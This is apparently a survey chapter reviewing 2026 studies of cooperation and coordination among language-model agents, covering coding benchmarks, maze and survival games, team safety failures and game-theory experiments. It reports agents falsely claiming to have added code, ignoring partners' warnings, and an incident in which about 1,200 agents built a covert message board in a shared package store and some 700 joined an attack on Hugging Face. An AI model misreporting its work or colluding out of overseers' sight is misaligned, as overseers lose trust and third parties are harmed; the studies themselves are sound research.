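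In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team would succeed if the agent investigated and fail if it did not. Team success was worth 1 in total. If the fee is k and the agent's share of the team reward is α, helping is profitable for the agent only when

α > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent needs more than 45% of the team reward to gain from helping. With a smaller share, helping still benefits the team but leaves the agent worse off. A share of the team reward is much closer than a payment for each message to the stake in Tomasello and colleagues' account, although it gives the agent a stake in the team's success and not in the partner's welfare as such.

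GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions to help closely tracked its own share. It never helped when its share was just below the break-even point, helped 69% of the time at that point, and always helped just above it. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised protecting the partner from the unsafe option. The present-episode explanation fits Sol's behaviour well but cannot account for Fable 5's.

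Fable 5 was much less helpful when its partner was another agent instead of a script. With another agent, it investigated 56% of the time when there was no fee, 6% when the fee was 0.15 and never when it was 0.40. Its willingness to help a scripted partner at a loss did not extend to a partner whose actions it could not count on.

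## Teams that write code and solve problems

The agents in Yadav and colleagues' company only had to pass facts to one another, and a fact is equally useful whoever sends it. Programmers on a shared project have a harder job because their code has to fit together. If one programmer changes the inputs a function takes and another's code still calls it the old way, the program breaks, even though each part worked on its own.

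Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, wrote 652 tasks to find out how well two agents handle this problem.

### Two features in one program

The tasks come from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages. The researchers wrote 199 features (small additions or repairs) for these projects, each with tests and a reference solution. In every task, two agents each implement one feature, starting from the same version of a project. The researchers checked that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passed all the tests. But the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

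Each agent sees only its own feature and edits its own copy of the project. It cannot see its partner's edits but can send messages at any time. When both agents have finished, software merges their changes. If the standard merge does not produce a working program, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, and then has a small language model resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

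For comparison, a single agent adds both features. One agent could therefore do the whole job, and the agents depend on each other because of how the researchers divided it. Since the two agents succeed or fail together, CooperBench is close to a pure coordination game.

| Model | One agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
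| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a 25% success rate for pairs, about half that of a single agent. Their detailed counts show a slightly smaller drop for GPT-5, from 315 tasks completed by a single agent to 183 by pairs, or 42%. The drop for MiniMax-M2 was 61%.

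The loss was greatest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that easy tasks leave agents enough capacity to coordinate. On the hardest tasks, a single agent usually fails too, so working in a pair can't lower performance much.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work. But at the two-agent success rate per feature, three features would all work about 57% of the time and four about 47%, so the larger teams did worse than the extra features alone would explain.

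### A failed pair

In one failed task, two agents each had to add an option to a function in Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. The function groups items by a property, such as users by city. Agent 1's option would make the grouping case-sensitive, so that "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. It had to be off by default, to match how the library sorts. Agent 2's option would list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the function's list of inputs, so independent edits would conflict.

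The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They identified the lines they both needed to change, agreed that Agent 1 would edit them first, and worked out where the second option should go. Agent 2 then added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict. It said in its status message that case sensitivity was on by default. Agent 1 had mentioned the correct default earlier, but Agent 2 never confirmed it. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the pair failed the task.

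Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (agreeing on where to edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). The Jinja agents discussed line numbers at length but said little about the values that the tests would check.

### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, and some of these helped them avoid conflicting changes. When the first message contained a plan, the agents' changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. Early plans also helped agents in the dining philosophers problem.

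Pairs that could exchange messages succeeded no more often than pairs that could not, partly because of how the benchmark merges code. With the standard merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 17%. When the software also repaired simple conflicts, this advantage disappeared. The messages had mostly prevented problems that the software could fix anyway, so they would be more useful on a project without automatic repairs. But they did little to prevent deeper mismatches like the one in the Jinja task, which merging tools do not fix.

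The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's work did not exist. For example, one agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner explained where its code would go. The first agent still wrote its part as if that code would not be there.

In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not see the agent's copy of the code, so it had no way to find out.

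Poor communication accounted for the remaining 26%. One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer. Other agents sent vague replies or repeated the same status report. These percentages come from the researchers' judgement of only 50 attempts, so the order of the three causes is uncertain.

In some exchanges, an agent seems to disregard its partner. In one, an agent working on a section warned its partner that there would be a conflict if the partner added it too. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's version, which contained a mistake, and the tests failed. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, argues that the way developers train models does not teach them to use language socially.

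However, the partner gained nothing by ignoring the warning, since both agents failed. This differs from withholding information to bargain with it. Another explanation, which Khatua and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that training teaches models to be cautious about claims they cannot check. That caution is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but in CooperBench an agent has to rely on its partner's claims about code it cannot see.

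### The comparison with people

To check whether dividing the work makes these tasks hard for anyone, Khatua and colleagues added human developers to the final version of the study, which they presented at the COLM conference in October 2026. Human pairs solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10.

The abstract gives no sample size. If these figures are counts from only ten tasks, the true rate could be from about 60% to 98% for people and from 11% to 60% for agents. People are probably better at this, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

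The final version also addresses the possibility that the agents could not write the code. Even when each agent could add its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. In the list of causes, the researchers now group broken promises with wrong expectations and add trouble with version control, the software that programmers use to track and merge changes.

### Two halves of a maze

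Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested collaboration without programming. Two agents each received a copy of the same 6×6 maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to find a route by talking, and both had to agree to every move. For comparison, a single agent received both copies and solved the maze alone.

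The score measures how much of the route the agents completed. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone. The drop was especially large for small distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies of it averaged only 0.39, compared with 0.88 for two copies of o3.

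In one conversation, two copies of Grok-3 misunderstood each other because they used different orders for coordinates. The first agent gave each square's row and then its column, without explaining this, and the second assumed the opposite order. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. They then disagreed about whether the square at (1,2) was a wall, and the first agent gave way even though its own map showed a clear path there. Either convention would have worked if both agents had used it, as with the light in Cat and Dog.

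The opening message mattered a great deal. When o3 and GPT-4.1-mini worked together, they averaged 0.77 if o3 went first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. In one example, o3 began by listing every square on its map, stating which number was the row and asking about particular hidden squares. GPT-4.1-mini began with a loose description of the squares next to the start. In an example where o3 went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style and planned only one or two moves ahead.

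Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over. This raised the scores of both weak models they tested. o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote the message, so it could not have given away the route. Its main contribution was a clear way of describing the squares. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

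### Separating coordination from competence

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) allows for basic ability by scoring individual and joint achievements separately within the same game, instead of using a single agent's score. In alem, a long survival game, agents explore, mine, trade, make tools and fight. They earn base rewards for ordinary progress and coordination rewards for tasks that involve a partner. For example, two agents might have to strike the same target at the same moment, or one might have to finish mining a block soon after the other starts.

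Some of these joint tasks give no reward unless enough agents take part. Others are Stag Hunts, where an agent can get a small, safe reward by acting alone. By default, only agents that take part receive the coordination reward. A low coordination score could therefore reflect caution as well as lack of skill.

A single setting controls how difficult coordination is without changing the map. At higher settings, more tasks need the whole team and agents have less time for handovers. Agents' specialisms also matter more. On the hardest setting, an agent that attempts a job outside its specialism succeeds only 10% of the time.

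Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each working in a team with copies of itself. They also trained agents with four reinforcement-learning methods for comparison. The table shows some of the results on the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum reward in each category.

| Team | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
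| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of the 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Best trained agents, after a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had no training on the game but matched agents that had trained on it for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score among the language models but coordinated less well than Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each played only ten games per setting, but GPT-5.4 coordinated far less well than Gemini in all three settings.

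GPT-5.4 traded with teammates more than any other model, averaging 48.9 trades compared with Gemini's 29.3. But frequent trading did not mean good coordination, as GPT-5.4 revived fallen teammates only half as often.

In alem, communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. This need not conflict with CooperBench, because the two tasks require different kinds of coordination. To strike a target together in alem, agents mainly have to agree on where and when to act. The CooperBench agents were also fairly good at agreeing on where to act, but they failed because their code had to match in other ways too.

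### Work that belongs to nobody

In a larger team, each agent can leave a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies this behaviour and calls it diffusion of responsibility.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

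(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents put first. In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided the job among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model as the manager. The manager could read the code but not change it, and the programmers could not message one another.

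Across the five Claude models in the study, programs written by single agents caught more sepsis cases than those written by teams, by an average of 24 percentage points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Many kept to their assigned part even though nobody else was looking after the whole program.

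When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the 24-point gap shrank to 4 points. This adjustment cannot prove that the three behaviours caused the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles, teams again made less safe choices, but the same behaviours explained the difference much less well.

The researchers tried many remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did making every programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program. A group chat helped two of the stronger models somewhat with the sepsis task. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and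 on the sepsis task it brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

The specification did not make agents more likely to test the program or discover harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each programmer more cautious about its own part, while the safety lead looked after the whole program.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that had less reason to work as a team. Each agent served a different user, and the users had to share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. When the users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent that served all the users achieved 64%.

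Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop.

### What a leader adds

Several of these failures become less common when one agent directs the others. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026), the benchmark's website, reported a new run with four arrangements. Pairs that shared their work through version control completed 51% of the tasks, and a single agent completed 56%. Teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notepad completed 61%. A version without the team's protocol did just as well, at 62%. The 5-point difference between ordinary pairs and a single agent could be chance. The led teams' 10-point advantage over ordinary pairs is less likely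 to be, but those teams had shared tools as well as a leader.

Paliskara and colleagues added a lead to the teams that shared a computing budget. The lead had no jobs of its own, and in some versions it could only give advice. Every version improved the results at every team size. A lead instructed to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform a single agent that served everyone.

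A leader was not always necessary, though. In another of their tests, four agents each had to get a repair into a shared program before a deadline, and there was not enough time for all four repairs. Giving Opus 5 agents the order of priority worked about as well as giving them a leader. The agents had lacked an agreed order, which a leader can also provide.

Having a leader did not solve every problem, either. When placing group orders for food or travel, agents often committed before reading a message that had already arrived. The researchers reran failed attempts and allowed only a leader to place the order. Opus 5 teams then met the user's request 47% of the time, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the attempts unchanged. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

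The sepsis teams also had a manager from the start, but no agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program. The failures most specific to teams without a leader come from having no common priorities or nobody to check the work as a whole. A leader prevents these failures only if the job includes setting priorities and checking the whole. Unread messages and false reports of finished work can occur in any team.

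Software can also enforce commitments without a leader. In *Relic*, a system by Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), agents respond to repeated problems by proposing rules, such as requiring a review whenever somebody changes code that others rely on. Once the team approves a rule, the software applies it to later work. On 47 CooperBench tasks, ordinary pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents completed 13, a single agent completed 26 and pairs using Relic completed 28. Pairs using Relic completed more than twice as many tasks as ordinary pairs, but their two-task lead over a single agent is too small to show that they were better.

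Enforcing the rules seems to help more than only letting agents read them. In a separate test, Du and colleagues gave the rules to agents that had not helped write them. The agents' programs behaved correctly in 25% of the tested cases without the rules, 35% when the agents could read them and 41% when the software also enforced them.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer models complete more tasks together than older ones did, but the drop in success from splitting the work has not shrunk steadily. In the January results for CooperBench, GPT-5 lost 42% of its solo success when it worked in pairs. In the May run, ordinary pairs lost 8%. In Du and colleagues' sample, pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 lost half of their solo success. The models, tools and selection of tasks all differed, so these figures do not form a trend.

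Du and colleagues also considered 183 of the 652 feature pairs broken and excluded them from their main results. If neither a single agent nor two agents working together could complete those tasks, all the earlier success rates are too low, but the relative loss from working in pairs is about right.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team for each of five models. On the sepsis task, the gap between the two was about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1, but 35 for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result from the model's general ability.

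How information reaches the agents can matter more than which model they use. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a clinic where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 93% of the time and a single agent 97%. When the same kind of information arrived over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 57%, while the single agent still succeeded 93% of the time.

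In most of the Opus 5 teams' failures with patients whose information was scattered, the last agent to act already had everything it needed. The Opus 5 team's overall success rate rose from 71% to 95% when the agents got clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. A single agent without those instructions reached 84%.

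### Coordination through a shared store

All the agents so far knew that they had partners or were sharing something with others. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and one shared place to save notes. But the instructions described it as each agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents.

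Two of the agents each had half of a problem. In one run with GPT-6 Astra, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the other had to add up the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither could see the other's number.

Each agent first found the store empty and saved its own result under the name used in its problem. When they looked again, each saw a new entry with the name of the value it was missing. Each read that entry, multiplied the two numbers and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

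The researchers ran 50 groups in each condition, and a colleague independently rebuilt the experiment. When the agents shared a store, both members of the pair submitted the right answer in 49 groups in the original experiment and 47 in the rebuilt one. When each agent had a private store, no group succeeded in either version.

Success also depended on an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Agents read an entry written by another agent in all 50 groups that had this instruction, but in only one group without it. Agents without the instruction still checked the workspace at the start, when it was empty, but not after their partner had written to it. Some models saved their partial results in every group, while others never did.

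This shows that agents can coordinate without being told to, but not that they intend to help. An agent that saves a number for its own later use also makes it available to others. One of the agents with a self-contained problem found a wrong answer under the name it had used, because another agent had overwritten its entry. It ignored that number and submitted its own correct answer. Abrahamsson and colleagues leave open whether any of the agents meant to communicate.

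The same mechanism has already operated outside an experiment. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in supposedly separate OpenAI tests noticed one another's traces in a shared store of software packages and turned part of it into a message board, which gave them a way to work together that nobody had provided. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

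## Cooperation before and after post-training

Almost all the agents discussed so far ran on post-trained models, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which stage of training made them cooperate. If models pick up cooperation from human writing, a base model should already have it. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this by having different versions of the same models play the same games.

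The study used three versions of models from each of seven open families: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version then optimised against preferences or rewards. The models have only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

The researchers chose seven games. In the first six, each player has two choices.

- **Public goods:** keep a point or put it into a shared pool that grows.
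- **Common resource:** take a little or a lot from a resource that yields less per unit as the total taken rises.
- **Donation:** pay a cost to benefit the other two players, or pay nothing.
- **Volunteer:** pay a cost so that everyone benefits, or hope that somebody else pays.
- **Assurance:** join a project that succeeds only if enough players join, or take a safe payoff.
- **Trust:** one player decides whether to invest, and two others decide whether to return part of the gains.
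- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two players each claim an amount. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher one pays a penalty.

Each version made one-shot decisions and played 200 rounds with copies of itself. In the 200-round games, the prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and instructed the model to aim for a high long-run score. The model could see either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

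### The public-goods game in numbers

Suppose three players have 1 point each. Each point they contribute to the pool becomes 1.8 points, which are split equally, so every player, including the contributor, receives 0.6 points.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | – |

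Each player ends the round with 1.8 points if all contribute and 1.0 if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a player ends up 0.4 points better off by keeping its point. In the rule sB > C, C is this 0.4 and B is the 1.2 points that contributing gives the other two players between them. A player would gain from contributing only if its stake in their gains, s, were more than one third, and a single round gives it no such stake.

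Repeating the game can change this. Suppose the other players stop contributing for good once somebody withholds a point. The player who withheld gains 0.4 once and then loses 0.8 in every later round. If the game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, that player can expect 99 more rounds and a total loss of about 79 points. An agent that expected its partners to respond this way would have good reason to contribute, even if it cared only about its own long-run score. Low cooperation in the long games therefore often hurts the agent's own score as well as its partners' scores.

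### Longer histories reduced cooperation

When the models could see 40 rounds instead of 2, cooperation in the six two-choice games fell by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 for fine-tuned models and 11 for optimised models. It fell in every post-trained version but rose slightly in five of the seven base models. Most of the change in how models respond to history came with supervised fine-tuning. The 3-point difference between fine-tuned and optimised models could be due to chance.

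InternLM2 was the exception. Its base model lost 7.6 points with the longer history, but its two post-trained versions lost only 2 to 3.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline reinforces itself. When one agent fails to cooperate, its partner stops cooperating in response, and the record then gives both less reason to resume. A longer record also lets agents see older failures. This could partly explain why some base models hardly changed. The base version of SmolLM2 cooperated in more than 99% of its decisions in the five games with published rates for each family, so a longer record added almost no failures for it to react to.

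To separate the effect of the game's record from that of live partners, the researchers took saved public-goods games and asked post-trained models for one decision, with the record either visible or hidden. When the prompt described another round as likely, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points for fine-tuned models and 22 points for optimised ones. When the prompt described the round as the last, the drops were 16 points for fine-tuned models and 12 for optimised ones, though these varied a lot between model families.

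In the example above, keeping the point in the last round yields 0.4 more whatever happened before, so an agent that considered only its own payoff would ignore the record. These models seem to have responded to past treatment even when doing so could no longer affect anyone's later behaviour. However, hiding the record also made the prompt much shorter, which could have changed the answers in other ways.

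The effect of the final stage of training differed between one-shot tests and repeated play. In the public-goods game, optimised models contributed 9 points more often than fine-tuned models in single decisions, but 1 point less often in repeated play with the longer history. In the Volunteer game, the difference changed from 3 points more often to 7 points less often, and the shift was in the same direction in all seven families. A developer who tested only single decisions could conclude that preference training had made these models more cooperative.

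### When cooperating costs the player

Post-trained models cooperated less on average than base models in every two-choice game when 40 rounds were visible. The table shows the rates for five of the six games, averaged over the payoffs the researchers tried.

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
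| Volunteer | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The gap between base and optimised models is 44 points in Donation but only 9 in Assurance. In one version of Donation, each of three players starts with 2 points and can give up 0.6 so that each of the others gains 0.6. A player who donates always ends the round with 0.6 less than if it had kept its points, for example 2.6 instead of 3.2 when both of the others donate.

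In one version of Assurance, a player can take a certain 3 points or join a project that yields 3.6 points if at least two players join and nothing otherwise. The game is a kind of Stag Hunt. Joining is the better choice if at least one other player joins, so the game tests a player's expectation that its partners will join more than its willingness to give something up for them.

Post-trained models kept cooperating in Assurance, where they needed partners and stood to gain from joining them, but mostly stopped in Donation, where cooperating immediately lowered their own payoff. This fits the explanation that agents help when they have a stake in the present episode. But Assurance both requires partners and rewards the player who cooperates, while Donation does neither, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

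The models responded less strongly to payoffs within a single game. When Liu and colleagues tripled the cost of contributing in the public-goods game from 0.2 to 0.6 points, post-trained models' contributions fell from 42% to 31%, and base models' from 60% to 57%. The effect on post-trained models was clear, but much smaller than the difference between Donation and Assurance.

### Whether pretraining supplied the cooperation

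These results may mean that models learn to cooperate from human text and that post-training then weakens this tendency. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It uses a logit lens, which treats each layer as if it were the last, to show which answer the model favours at that point. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the base version of Llama 3 8B favoured cooperating by the middle layers, and this tendency reached about 0.99 near the end. The instruction-tuned version also favoured cooperating until its final layer, which shifted it back towards defecting.

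The base models' averages in COOPSHIFT are harder to interpret. In Donation, they cooperated 54% of the time whether a donation gave the other players 2.4 or 1.1 times what it cost the donor. A player choosing at random would cooperate 50% of the time and would not respond to payoffs either. Random choice could therefore explain part of the Donation rate, but it would not produce the 87% cooperation rate in Assurance.

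The results for each family help to explain this. The table gives average cooperation for the base and optimised versions, with 40 rounds visible.

| Family (base model) | Donation, base | Donation, optimised | Assurance, base | Assurance, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 5% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 4% | 99% | 75% |
| Tülu 3 (Llama 3.1) | 89% | 6% | 99% | 74% |
| Zephyr (Mistral) | 48% | 15% | 73% | 82% |
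| InternLM2 | 42% | 35% | 41% | 80% |
| OLMo 3 | 2% | 1% | 96% | 68% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (Qwen3) | 1% | 3% | 100% | 69% |

In Donation, only the base versions of Mistral and InternLM2 cooperated at rates near the 54% average. Three base models cooperated nearly all the time in both games, which could mean that they were very cooperative or that their choices did not depend on the game. The Traveler's Dilemma gives some reason to suspect the second. High claims are the cooperative choice there, but base SmolLM2's claims averaged only about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A tendency to choose the first option would produce both results if the cooperative action and the lowest claim came first in their lists. The logit lens result for Llama could have a similar cause, since Llama 3.1, a close relative of that model, is one of the three.

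The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 almost never donated in Donation but almost always joined the project in Assurance, which accounts for most of the rise in average cooperation from 54% to 87% between the two games. The base version of OLMo 3 also volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering required a small sacrifice and 30% when it required a large one. The high Assurance average is therefore good evidence that some base models respond to incentives, but poor evidence that pretraining makes models willing to make sacrifices to help, because the models that responded most clearly to the game also gave least.

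The effect of post-training also varied. In the public-goods game, average contributions fell from 99% to 23% in the three families whose base models nearly always contributed, and rose from 28% to 47% in the other four. Some of this movement was inevitable, because a model that starts near 100% can only fall. But the 21-point drop in the overall average came entirely from the first three families, whose base behaviour is the hardest to interpret. In the common-resource game, by contrast, every family cooperated less after post-training.

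These results mean that the base models' average of about 55% cannot be used to measure how much cooperation models inherit from human writing. They do not rule out that models inherit some, because a prompt that asks a base model to pick a labelled option may not bring out what it has learned about people.

The effect of post-training on cooperation also depends on the stage. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade family through six stages of post-training. In five of the games with the longer history, cooperation fell from 46% in the base model to 39% after training on human preferences. It then rose to 53% after a stage that rewarded the model for following instructions exactly, and stayed at 52% to 54% through later training on mathematics and code. None of these stages involved a game with a partner. The instruction-following stage also made the model much less responsive to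 payoffs, which may partly explain its higher cooperation.

### The same games across developers

Developers rarely release the base versions of large commercial models, so researchers can compare these models only with one another. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public-goods games. The prompts labeled the options with randomly chosen letters and varied their order, so a habit of picking the first option could not be mistaken for cooperation.

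Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. In six coordination games, including two Stag Hunts, the models' scores ranged only from 62% to 85%. The models differed much more in how often they passed up a gain at a partner's expense than in how well they matched their choices to a partner's.

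Successive models from OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions. Affonso bases these trends mostly on the companies' smaller models. The table compares models from the same product line.

| Product line | Earliest | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 39% | GPT-5 Mini: 6% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 29% | Gemini 3 Flash: 57% |

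The larger models do not follow these trends. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only 36%. A developer's later models can thus be more or less cooperative than its earlier ones, so the "generations" in the study are better read as separate results than as a steady trend.

Another weakness of the comparison between large and small models is that the large ones may have had more cooperative partners. Nine of the largest models played only against fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its partner's last move, with a single trial for each combination. The other 16 models also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

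Both models mainly reciprocated, so their cooperation rates depended on how often their partners cooperated. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner defected, compared with 68.5% and 5% for Haiku 4.5. If partners had cooperated with each model half the time, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds and Haiku in 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. This adjustment probably goes too far, since some of the programs cooperated with Opus because it had cooperated with them. Even with the adjustment, GPT-5 Nano would cooperate in only about 2% of rounds, so the models still differ widely.

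### What the developer's name can explain

The developer was the main predictor of cooperation in Affonso's data. Post-training is a plausible reason, since developers pretrain their models on much of the same public text. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method, in which a model learns partly from a written set of principles, may have made the large Claude models highly cooperative.

The evidence for this is indirect. Developers also differ in their choice of training text, model size and model design, and all of these can change between generations. Without the base versions, nobody outside the companies can tell which change mattered. Affonso acknowledges that the data are not enough to identify the cause.

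The developer also matters less than the headline result suggests. The models' rates average 60% for Anthropic, 30% for OpenAI, 35% for Google and 34% for DeepSeek. Most of the difference is between Anthropic and the other developers, and rates among OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 54%. The models' written reasons for their choices show a similar pattern. Claude models explained their choices in a recognisably similar way, but when they were excluded, the explanations did not group by developer.

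Instructions cannot explain the differences, because every model received the same rules and none had a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company usually gives a deployed agent. Such instructions can have a large effect. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) reports that they reversed a model's default cooperation in a trust game. To show that training caused a difference, researchers have to change the training, for example by fine-tuning on documents about people or by reinforcement learning inside games.

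### Cooperation in the last round

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, ten in most games. The last round is a useful test of interdependence because the partner can no longer respond, so an agent that had cooperated only to keep its partner cooperating should stop.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
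| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved as the present-episode explanation predicts. It cooperated in more than half its games until round 9, then defected in all 61 games in round 10. GPT-4.1 did nearly the same. People also cooperate less as the end approaches, and usually only 10% to 20% still cooperate in the last round.

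Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which is consistent with it treating that round like any other and cooperating with almost every partner that had just cooperated. Some of its partners were programs that always defected, which would lower its overall rate. If about six in ten partners cooperated in round 9, the model would have reached 57% by cooperating with 93% of them and 4.5% of the rest.

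The model's payoff in the episode cannot explain this cooperation. Affonso calls such behaviour cooperation as a "terminal value", meaning that the model cooperates for the sake of cooperating, not to gain something later. The study also raises the possibility that the model did not work out what the last round implied. The games do not show which explanation is right. Malenfant's experiment makes a lack of understanding less likely for a later Claude model, Fable 5, which correctly answered questions about the payoffs and still helped a scripted partner at a loss to itself.

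It is more plausible that small models fail to notice when the game is about to end. Liu and colleagues gave their models identical records of past play and varied only the description of the future. In the public-goods game, the models contributed 74% of the time when the prompt announced the last round and 73% when it gave a 99% chance of another, averaged over all three stages of training. In the donation game, the difference was only 3 percentage points.

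In the common-resource game, post-training made cooperation depend more on the prospect of playing with the same partners again. When the game was likely to continue, base models held back 6 points more often, fine-tuned models 14 points and optimised models 25. Post-training had no consistent effect of this kind in the other games.

### Fitting the two studies together

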